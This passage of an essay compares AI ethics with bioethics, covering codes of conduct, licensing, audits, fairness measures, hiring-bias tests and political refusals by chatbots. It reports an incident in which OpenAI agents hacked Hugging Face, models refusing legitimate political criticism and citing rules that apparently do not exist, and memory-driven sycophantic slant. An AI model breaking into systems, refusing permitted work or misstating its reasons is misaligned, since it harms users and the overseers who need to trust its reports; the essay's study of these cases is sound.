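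One good reply is that medicine had to build its norms too. Its long history did not by itself make doctors respect their patients, as the American Medical Association's 1847 code shows. The association drew up principles for research only when it needed some for the Nuremberg trial. Much of the improvement came in response to disasters, sometimes within a few years.

In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that AI development had been through no such transformative moment, but it may be going through one now. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called this "a warning shot", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct, which it had started writing before the hack. Suleyman used the hack to argue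 that AI companies should coordinate.

Microsoft's draft code differs from a doctor's code because it governs the conduct of the company's models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, may not hide their reasoning, and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Such a code describes a good model, but it does not tell an engineer when to refuse to build a product or what to do about a manager who hides a bad test result.

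Part of Mittelstadt's point still holds despite the reply. A developer may never learn what happened to the people her system rejected, whereas a surgeon often sees soon whether an operation has worked. Mittelstadt cites research finding that professionals behave less ethically when distant from their potential victims. Developers also work in large teams, so nobody fully understands the whole system and a fault can rarely be traced to one person.

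Institutions could reduce the distance between developers and the people their systems affect. Lange's version of the fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to look for harm, so a company breaches it by not looking when it could detect a pattern of harm across its users' conversations. Lange admits that this monitoring would give the company more power over its users. Even with this monitoring, a developer whose system assesses a million people will know them as statistics, which is a lasting difference from medicine.

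### Turning principles into practice

Doctors seldom reason explicitly from the four principles. According to Mittelstadt, they mostly work within hospital policies that already reflect the principles, and compare hard cases with earlier ones. Committees, professional boards and accreditation bodies help decide what counts as good practice. In 2019 AI development had no proven equivalent of these arrangements. Researchers had devised ways to bring values into design, for example by involving the people affected, but had tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to cut costs. Mittelstadt wrote that these methods changed how teams worked but did not ensure that the finished system reflected any particular value.

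Companies have since developed something close to that. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar document of general values and explicit rules, which OpenAI has revised since 2024 in response to public feedback and people's use of its models. Microsoft plans to train its models on its own code of conduct after six weeks of public consultation. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Hospitals develop policy in roughly the same way, by writing a rule, watching how it works and revising it.

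This is an advance, although the method is not yet proven in the way Mittelstadt asked for. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and promises to be open about where it does not. The method also covers only part of the problem. A model that is honest, polite and easy to shut down can still apply a bad rule for screening tenants if the letting company chose it. Somebody in that company has to specify the principles for its own case, which is what Véliz wants committees to do.

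Whether an ethics committee can do its job depends on how secure it is. Google dissolved an AI ethics board in 2019, a week after forming it, according to a news report that Véliz cites. An American hospital cannot so easily abandon ethics consultation, because its accrediting body requires it. Véliz's guarantee of employment would protect the committee's members, but a company could still close the committee unless someone outside had the power to require one. AI companies can copy medicine's methods, but a company that copies the committee without the outside requirement leaves out much of what makes it effective.

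### Licences, auditors and the law

A patient harmed by a negligent doctor can sue, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Mittelstadt found little like this in AI, apart from particular areas such as data protection. The ACM and the IEEE can expel members, but those members can keep working because few countries require a licence to write software. He also cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical conduct. Codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

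Véliz proposes licensing computer scientists. A doctor who has a sexual relationship with a patient can lose her licence, and Véliz sees no reason to hold computer scientists to lower standards than doctors, lawyers and architects. Mittelstadt partly agrees, finding it odd to license the professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggests starting with high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police.

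Licensing would help most if the law required a licensed person to approve each high-risk system before use, as an engineer approves the plans for a bridge. She could refuse, and her employer could not easily find someone else to approve it, because any replacement would also risk losing a licence. But a licensing board can only punish departures from a standard, and software engineering has no well-defined standard of care. Nor can one person take responsibility for a model that hundreds of people trained and another company adapted to screen tenants. Mittelstadt himself argues that AI ethics must become an ethics of businesses, since blaming unethical individuals draws attention away from unethical business models. Licensing is therefore a partial answer, and suits the engineer who sets up the screening agent better than the company that trained the underlying model.

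The most recent American measures are aimed at companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

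This goes beyond a statement of principles, because it gives outsiders a role in checking the companies. It is still much weaker than a medical board. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Lange proposes stricter conditions for reviewers who check whether a developer properly monitors harm to its users. They should have no commercial relationship with the developer, see its training data and monitoring systems, and have the authority to publish what they find. An auditor hired by the company fails the first condition. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits and penalties for bad ones.

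The controls in the accord also address different problems from most of those that worry Véliz. The companies promised to check, for instance, that their models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Such checks might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they would not reveal an unfair rule about credit histories. Microsoft's draft code does not fill this gap, because a company can retrain a model that breaks the code, but retraining does not compensate anyone. Microsoft also rejects legal personhood for AI, so people or companies must answer for a breach, and rules for the model's behaviour cannot by themselves determine which people or companies are responsible.

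Binding law can do more. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply or use certain AI systems and provides for fines, although it does not license individual developers. The US government is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mittelstadt warned that AI would be harder to regulate than medicine because people use it in every sector, and any new rules have to fit each sector's existing law. That slows the work, but of the differences between AI and medicine, weak accountability is the one legislatures are best able to remove. Congress had to pass a law after Tuskegee to put American medical research under outside control, too.

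### Causes that ethics cannot repair

McLennan, Lee and colleagues, in *AI ethics is not a panacea*, give a reason to expect that much injustice would continue even if legislatures did all this and every AI company had licensed staff, a secure committee and a strict auditor. Their example comes from health care, where ethics institutions are strongest. A commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients predicted who needed extra care. Its designers left out race to avoid bias, and used the cost of a patient's care as the measure of need. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm greatly underestimated their needs.

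A good committee might have questioned the use of cost, but McLennan and colleagues doubt that a different measure would have been enough. The designers could have predicted deaths instead, but critically ill patients die more often in hospitals that disproportionately serve minorities, even after researchers adjust for how ill the patients were. Death records therefore also reflect unequal conditions. An algorithm can be equally accurate for every group and still reproduce the inequality in its data.

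McLennan and colleagues see some use in ethics frameworks, and they call one proposal for examining medical algorithms stage by stage a solid step forward. But they argue that careless design is only one cause of harm, and this limits what Véliz can promise. Decades of codes and committees in medicine did not remove the inequality reflected in the algorithm's training data. In housing, a committee could stop the screening agent from rejecting people merely because they have no credit history, but it could not raise their wages or build more flats. Even a fair agent would turn away an applicant who cannot afford the rent.

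## Discrimination and freedom of expression as the proper focus of AI ethics

The ethics committee that Véliz wants in every technology company would need an agenda. A hospital committee gets its list of problems from bioethics, with consent, the end of life and the allocation of scarce treatment near the top. On the middle position, a committee in an AI company would deliberate in much the same way but about different problems. The argument runs as follows:

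1. Bioethics has methods that people have tested on real cases for fifty years, such as specifying principles, comparing hard cases with earlier ones and reviewing a project before it starts.
2. The standard problems of bioethics concern bodies, patients and trials.
3. The most widespread harms of AI arise from data about people and from control over what people can say and read.
4. AI ethics should therefore borrow the methods of bioethics and set its own agenda, with discrimination and freedom of expression near the top.

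Some works come close to this position. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for people who run AI projects, traces the moral vocabulary of AI ethics to bioethics and human rights. Bioethics supplies values that protect individuals when a technology affects their interests and wellbeing, while human rights supply the social, political and legal entitlements that everyone has. Discrimination and free speech would then belong to AI ethics as matters of human rights, whether or not data science raises them. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022), in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, also take bioethics as a point of reference, but they suspect that codes of AI ethics have had little influence partly because of the kind of applied ethics behind them. They would add safety research, systems theory and impact assessment. They therefore trust the borrowed methods less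 than the argument above requires.

The claim about widespread harms has some support. Stahl (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, names discrimination, exclusion and political interference as frequent results of the spread of machine learning. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) lists freedom from discrimination and freedom of expression among the rights that AI threatens. Neither work measures how often these harms occur, which would be better evidence, since a problem can be prominent in the literature without being common.

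### How data produce discrimination

Ferrer and van Nuenen (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, use the term "digital discrimination" for unfair treatment that results from automated decisions. This can be unintentional. Suppose the letting company trains its screening agent on ten years of its own tenancies. The company has payment records only for applicants it accepted, so if its staff used to turn away applicants with foreign names, the agent learns little about how such applicants pay. If the staff also recorded every late payment by some tenants but overlooked some by others, the records exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The agent's predictions will repeat both faults.

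Deleting ethnicity from the records does not solve this, because a postcode, first language or former school may serve as a proxy variable, meaning one that correlates with ethnicity. If postcode correlates with arrears in the records, the agent will use it, whatever the reason for the correlation. The company may therefore reject one ethnic group far more often than another without ever asking about ethnicity.

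The outcome a program is trained to predict can also be a proxy. The letting company wants reliable tenants, but its files don't record reliability, so it might train the agent to predict complaints from neighbours instead. Some neighbours complain more readily about foreigners, and the agent would then learn their prejudice.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers now screen applications with language models, which learn from huge collections of text rather than from one company's files. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software to nearly all of the Fortune 500, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the ruling in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and test 14 language models for such discrimination.

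One experiment used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of fictitious applications for each. The two applications in a pair had the same education and work history and differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all 24,024 pairs. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

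Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, but only one model in the test dates from before 2024, so the early part of the trend is uncertain. Gao and colleagues regard the reversed gap, too, as a failure of equal treatment. An employer who wanted to favour Black applicants as compensation for past discrimination would have to adopt that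 policy openly, whereas this preference seems to be a by-product of training.

The test varies only names, so it cannot detect discrimination based on other details. A model that ignores names may still mark down applicants for things that are more common in one group, such as a particular school or a gap in employment. The results show that developers can reduce the crudest form of discrimination, but they provide little evidence about these proxies.

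Small gaps also matter more when many employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, one applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and send it the same information, half of all applicants are rejected by all ten. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that language models have correlated biases, and that these shut members of some groups out of hiring altogether more often than members of others. Bioethics offers little guidance on this, since a patient who distrusts one doctor can usually ask another.

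### When measures of fairness conflict

Gao and colleagues could assume that the two applicants in each pair deserved the same answer. Real groups often differ in the outcome a program predicts, which makes equal treatment harder to define.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for flats. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would fall behind with the rent, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. When the screening agent predicts that an applicant will fall behind (a positive prediction), it rejects them. In both groups, it rejects 80% of those who would fall behind (its true-positive rate) and 20% of those who would pay (its false-positive rate).

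| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall behind | 500 | 200 |
| – rejected correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Would pay reliably | 500 | 800 |
| – rejected wrongly | 100 | 160 |
| All rejections | 500 | 320 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 80% | 50% |

A reliable applicant has the same 20% risk of rejection in either group, so the agent is fair by that measure. But it is unfair by another measure, because 80% of rejections in group A are correct, compared with only 50% in group B.

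The difference comes from the base rates. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of positive predictions that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the group with the lower *p* has the lower share. The company could raise group B's share to 80% by cutting wrong rejections from 160 to 40 while still correctly rejecting the same 160 people. But group B's false-positive rate would then be 5%, and a reliable applicant from group A would be four times as likely to be refused a flat as one from group B.

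Changing an algorithm's settings cannot remove the conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, an algorithm cannot have both equal error rates and equally accurate predictions across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version of this result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They also consider statistical parity, which requires the same average score in each group. When base rates differ, parity conflicts with calibration, which requires a score of 30%, for example, to correspond to a real risk of 30% in every group. Parity also conflicts with the requirement that people with the same outcome receive the same average score in each group.

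A well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. The program's maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statistical claims could be true, and as Ratti describes the debate, one side accused the other of using the wrong notion of fairness.

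### Whether the principle of justice can choose a measure

Justice in bioethics begins with the traditional rule that equals should be treated equally, but the rule does not specify in what respect people must be equal. In tenant screening, for example, it could support three different measures of fairness. If error rates are equal across groups, applicants who would behave the same way as tenants have the same chance of rejection. If predictions are equally accurate, a rejection is equally well founded in each group. If rejection rates are equal, the same proportion of each group receives offers. A tenants' group, a landlord and a housing campaigner could each defend a different measure as just.

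The principle is more helpful for comparing the harms of different mistakes. The Belmont commissioners asked who bears the burdens of research, and we can ask the same about an agent's mistakes. A reliable applicant who is wrongly rejected loses a home, while the company loses some rent if it wrongly accepts someone, and it may be able to insure against that loss. This is a reason to look first at how often the agent rejects reliable people. If a program instead selects patients for extra care, a positive prediction brings help, and the worse mistake is to miss someone who is ill. Equally ill patients should have the same chance of selection, so the true-positive rate matters most.

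Still, an error rate can mislead even when it measures the right kind of mistake. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and the tenant example gives one reason to doubt that measure. If 500 people with perfect payment records joined group A and the agent accepted them all, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, although the agent would treat everybody else as before. The rate is therefore useful as a warning of unfairness but unconvincing as a definition of fairness. The difficulty also extends beyond ethnic groups. The same work notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races.

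Justice can therefore narrow the choice but not settle it. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for overriding a principle suggest also looking for an alternative that makes the conflict less serious. Instead of rejecting applicants whom the agent rates as risky, the company could ask them for a guarantor. The measures would still conflict, but a reliable applicant wrongly rated as risky could still get the flat, with some extra paperwork, if she found a guarantor.

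This favours borrowing the methods of bioethics, but they need to be combined with technical knowledge and other disciplines. Ratti distinguishes studying whether an AI system's outputs violate our norms, which takes little technical knowledge, from studying how to build a system that reflects them, which takes a good deal. Choosing a fairness measure is part of the second. Ferrer and van Nuenen found that computer science, law and sociology had each failed to resolve digital discrimination on its own, and there is no reason to expect bioethics to do better alone.

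### A health algorithm on both agendas

The commercial algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients is a data science problem in a hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients, so it passed a common test of fairness. But among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

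The designers made the decisive choice, to measure need by cost, before anyone could compare error rates. Bioethicists have long argued about what counts as medical need, and one of them might have asked why a patient who rarely gets to see a doctor should count as healthy. But to measure the size of the effect, that bioethicist would have needed scores, costs and diagnoses for thousands of patients, and someone who could analyse them.

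McLennan and colleagues want bioethicists to consider a wider range of concerns when judging whether AI is fair, because health data come from an unjust system. Algorithmic discrimination would then also be a concern of bioethics, which makes it hard to limit bioethics to questions about the body and leave questions about data to AI ethics.

### Automated moderation

Freedom of expression looks like a better example of a problem that bioethics has neglected. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information, so it covers readers as well as speakers. AI affects both when platforms use it to decide which posts stay online.

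Social media companies use such programs because their staff could not read every post. Here too, a low base rate can make most removals mistakes, even when the program is accurate. Suppose 1% of a million posts incite hatred, and a program removes 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It removes 9,500 hateful posts and 19,800 others, so about two removals in three are mistakes. If it also makes more mistakes with one dialect than with another, people who speak that dialect face discrimination as well as limits on their expression.

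Moderators can also remove too little. The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board has also protected an Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on Ali Khamenei, because people often use it to mean "down with Khamenei". A program that recognised only the literal meaning would remove the slogan.

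"Do no harm" is little help in deciding how readily a program should remove hateful posts, because leaving up a hateful post and removing a lawful one both do harm. If the company lowers the threshold for removal, the program catches more hateful posts but also silences more lawful speakers. The company has to decide how many lawful posts it is willing to remove for each hateful one.

### Refusals and "do no harm"

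A chatbot can restrict speech before anyone posts it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using an Australian internet address. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments that permit criticism, and 34% of those about governments that restrict it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude would produce a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles III but declined to produce one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or the leader of China.

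The Board used few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might lie in the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. Models might mistake criticism for a call to action, but *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides evidence against this. Three of the models it examines refused some requests for political criticism that they classified, when asked, as not mobilising anyone. A fourth, the Chinese model Doubao, would not classify the requests at all. Four models are a small sample, and the test measures agreement with the researchers' own coding, but the three models' refusals do not seem to result from confusing criticism with mobilisation.

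It is unclear whether a refusal violates free expression, since the user can still write the flyer herself and the treaty binds governments rather than companies. The Board relies instead on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give companies a responsibility to respect human rights. It also points out that many products run on the same few models, so one model's refusals can recur across many products without users knowing why. The comparison with censorship therefore becomes stronger as people rely more on these models to write, though "restriction" is a safer word for now.

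Claude Opus 4's stated reasons for one refusal were that the material might put individuals at risk, inflame tensions or be used in ways the model could not control. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused. As an argument, though, these reasons rest on non-maleficence, and they would rule out most protest.

Bioethics can answer part of that argument. If the danger falls on the person who wants the flyer, respect for autonomy requires warning her and then letting her decide, as with a risky operation. Refusing for her own good would be the paternalism that doctors have largely given up. But this answer does not cover speech that hurts somebody else. A true report about bribery can end a minister's career, and a doctor trained to avoid harm might count that heavily against publishing it. Under human rights law, whoever wants to restrict the report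 must prove that the restriction has a basis in law, serves a recognised aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

A bioethicist would recognize much of this test, because it resembles the conditions that Beauchamp and Childress set for overriding a principle. She could apply the same reasoning to a moderation rule, but she would have to start from the presumption that lawful speech is permitted even when it does some harm. The middle position is right on this point, because the method of bioethics carries over but that presumption has to come from elsewhere.

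### Political slant

A chatbot may favour one political side even if it refuses no requests. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a test conducted before Sweden's autumn 2026 election. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the centre, except for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. However, the centre is also a political position, and it shifts when the parties change theirs.

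Other researchers compare how a model treats opposing sides. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. They scored whether the paired answers were consistent in rhetoric and in helpfulness, meaning equally substantial and direct. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. It scored 38% for rhetoric and 76% for helpfulness. Two versions of Grok had the best and worst average scores among the commercial models, so a model's name is a poor guide to its slant.

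Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides alike. Its score rose from 21% to 62% for consistent rhetoric and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the asymmetry. It is less clear that they always should, because symmetry is fair only when the two sides are alike in the relevant respect. If one side of a dispute has much better evidence, a model that treats both the same misleads its readers. Unequal base rates raise a similar difficulty.

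Most audits also leave out the information a model has about its user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research arguing that such audits partly measure sycophancy, because models adapt their answers to the kind of person the auditor appears to be. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in real accounts just before the American midterm elections, in which 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same political questions twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It made the slant differ by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, beyond the ordinary variation between answers. Two language models rated the slant without being told which answers used memory, and they found an explicit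 voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

These results are preliminary and the average effect is small, but it could still matter because many people ask such questions. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, the share of American adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40%. The hiring and election tests therefore support a modest version of the claim about widespread harms, in which the effects reach many people but are often slight for each.

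Bioethics has more to offer here than the middle position suggests. Doctors once hid cancer diagnoses from patients and now have a duty to tell the truth. By that standard, a chatbot that invents a reason for refusing is worse than one that refuses without giving a reason. The Oversight Board found models citing rules that apparently did not exist. Informed consent also depends on access to information and freedom from undue influence, and bioethicists know that emphasis can affect a patient's decision. A surgeon who says that 90 patients in 100 survive an operation will get more consent than one who says that 10 die. The slant that ChatGPT's memory produced seems to work in a similar way, through emphasis rather than open advice, although it is much milder than covert persuasion.

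The comparison with medicine fails on enforcement. A medical board can discipline a doctor who misinforms patients, and it can appeal to evidence that most doctors accept. A public body with the same power over political answers would endanger free expression. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, regards the claim that companies do this as speculative, but regards the refusals that the Oversight Board measured as a real problem. Even if the Commission is right about the companies, someone in government would have to decide which answers are distorted. Medical institutions are therefore a risky model for this part of AI ethics. Requiring companies to disclose their rules and publish government requests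 would be safer.

### Physical harm and loss of control

A committee that considered only discrimination and free expression would have little to say about a driverless car that hits a cyclist, or about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. A defender of the middle position can reply that the argument concerns the most widespread harms, and that biased screening affects far more people than crashes or break-ins do. But the severity of a harm and the chance of undoing it also matter when setting an agenda. An applicant who suffers discrimination may be able to sue, whereas no court could help much if people lost control of an AI system and could not shut it down.

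Leaving out safety is also odd for someone who admires the methods of bioethics. Those methods, such as reviewing a project before it starts and letting an outsider stop it, suit dangerous experiments particularly well. In the 1970s molecular biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on how to contain the organisms. Ratti notes that some writers already treat AI safety as a form of non-maleficence.

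Leaving AI safety to its own researchers may be a sensible way to divide research, but a company has to decide whether to release a whole system. Training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon may also make it refuse to help with a protest flyer, and a committee that considered only one of these refusals would misjudge the training. The middle position is more plausible if it treats discrimination and free expression as two important concerns among others.

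### Bioethics outside the hospital

The premise that bioethics deals with bodies, patients and trials fits its early decades in North America better than it fits the field as a whole. Public health ethics deals with populations, and Cambraia and Pyrrho (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Injustice*, describe a Latin American tradition particularly concerned with unequal access to health care and the fair distribution of what technology brings. They criticise debates about AI for considering its effects on a universal human being, when women and people in poorer regions often suffer first. They also discuss surveillance, disinformation and the hidden workings of algorithms, and suggest that manipulating information and the behaviour of whole populations may become a new cause of illness.

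These bioethicists already work on much of what the middle position reserves for AI ethics. But they approach disinformation partly through its effects on health, which limits the cases they can cover. A false rumour about a vaccine can make people ill, but removing a lawful post about taxes usually does not, and a bank's credit model can treat people unjustly without harming their health. Bioethicists could define "health" broadly enough to cover such cases, but then nearly every social problem would belong to bioethics, and AI ethics would exclude almost nothing by taking its agenda from there. If "health" keeps its ordinary meaning, both fields deal with discrimination, but most disputes about political speech fall outside bioethics.

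## Who counts as a human subject when an autonomous system is studied

A committee with the power to stop a study has to know which studies that power covers, even if bioethicists disagree about the limits of their field. In the United States, the Common Rule settles this through a series of tests about the institution running the study, the study's purpose, and how investigators obtain information about people.

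If an AI agent writes to 1,000 shop owners and negotiates prices with them, each owner spends time on the exchange, may concede more than she meant to, and may not realise that she is bargaining with a program. Whether the Common Rule protects her depends on who runs the agent and why, even though all of this can happen to her regardless of either.

### Who has to follow the rule

The current text of the Common Rule is in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule covers human-subjects research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that does such research with federal support must promise in writing to comply. The National Science Foundation's *Policies and Procedures* lists the Department of Transportation and the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies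 concerned, so the rule reaches well beyond medicine. Some universities also apply it to research without federal money. The University of Arkansas' *Decision Chart 1* requires committee approval for human-subjects research "regardless of funding status".

A company that pays for its own tests of an agent normally has no duty under the rule. In PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, who directs that association for research-ethics professionals, lists commercial ownership of data among three reasons why much AI research is not reviewed. The funding test probably excludes more work on AI agents than any other test, because companies do so much of that work.

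### Research or ordinary business

The activity must also be research. The rule keeps the Belmont commissioners' criterion of "generalizable knowledge", and its definition of research expressly includes testing and evaluation. The criterion is especially hard to apply to AI because the same experiment can both improve a product and answer a scientific question.

SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) says that a developer who collects data only to train or check an algorithm is still seeking general knowledge, unless nobody will use the algorithm beyond the original data. SACHRP was the committee that advised the US health secretary on protecting people in research. It compared a tool for wider use to a diagnostic test, which its makers have to try on some people before they can offer it to others, and wanted the same oversight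 for both. On that view, a university lab that uses 1,000 shop owners to improve an agent for use on other shop owners is doing research, even if it never publishes a paper.

This may be too broad, because nearly every product test is meant to help with customers outside the test. By the same reasoning, a retailer that tries two window displays in one branch before choosing one for the rest would be doing research. This matters little in practice, since the rule does not apply to most retailers, but the example suggests that plans for wider use are not enough to make a test research.

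The rule also excludes four activities from its definition of research: journalism and scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, the collection of information solely for criminal justice, and authorised national security operations. The police could therefore have an agent question suspects online in an authorised investigation, and keep systematic records of their answers, without doing research in the legal sense.

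### Contact and private information

A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information during research, either through contact with the person or from their private information.

Contact means that the investigator learns something through an intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Interventions include physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes the investigator makes to a person or her surroundings for research. Interactions include any communication or interpersonal contact between the investigator and the person. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) point out in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that interaction is the weaker condition. Patients in a trial who get only their usual care receive no intervention, but they still count as subjects because assigning them to a group at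 random is a form of interaction.

A person is a human subject, even if the investigator never contacts her, when the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information about her and can readily identify her. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that she could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if she gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that nobody would make it public, as with a medical record.

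Interaction means contact "between investigator and subject", but when an autonomous agent contacts people, the researchers may not write or even read its messages. A committee should still count those messages as interaction. A researcher who posts a questionnaire is communicating with the people who answer it, and an agent does the same job with more freedom over the wording. Sending someone an agent to negotiate with also changes her surroundings for research purposes, so there is a good case for calling it an intervention as well.

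Unlike a questionnaire, an agent can choose its own questions, so the lab may also end up holding private information that nobody planned to collect. For example, the agent may ask an owner why she cannot lower her price and learn that her husband is ill.

### Two readings of "about whom"

The hardest words in the definition are "about whom", because an investigator can get information from a person that is about something else, such as the price of coffee. Committees disagree about whether that person is a subject. Kaushik and colleagues quote two opposed policies. Whittier College says that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. At Loyola University, a study counts as human-subjects research if the researchers obtain data through direct or indirect interaction and will publish or present them, whatever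 the data are about. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, leaned towards the narrow reading when it described human-subjects research as involving a person "whose responses are the object of the study".

Kaushik and colleagues defend the narrow reading for crowdworkers, whom researchers pay small sums online for tasks such as writing questions or labelling text. They cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and were presented at leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 mentioned ethics committee review or an exemption.

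Some crowdwork studies clearly have human subjects. In one, researchers paid two groups of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid one group another 15 cents whenever a question fooled an AI model. They compared the two groups' questions to learn how the set-up had influenced the workers. In another study, workers marked parts of speech so that researchers could train a model, and the information they provided was about language rather than about themselves.

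The argument for leaving out workers who only label data goes roughly like this:

1. The way we classify a task should depend on the task and not on who performs it.
2. Researchers sometimes label data themselves, so either they and the crowdworkers are all human subjects or none of them are.
3. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves.
4. Crowdworkers who label data are therefore not human subjects either, but extra members of the research team.

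Kaushik and colleagues add that if using information from someone made that person a subject, every member of a research team would be one, because colleagues constantly use information from each other. They want employment law to protect workers who are not subjects. Their position is convincing for people who label data, since they know they are working and get paid for it. But a worker's status can change with the researchers' questions. In another study, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers sorted the human messages by type of offensive language. Anyone who used those categories to find out which workers were most abusive would be studying the workers.

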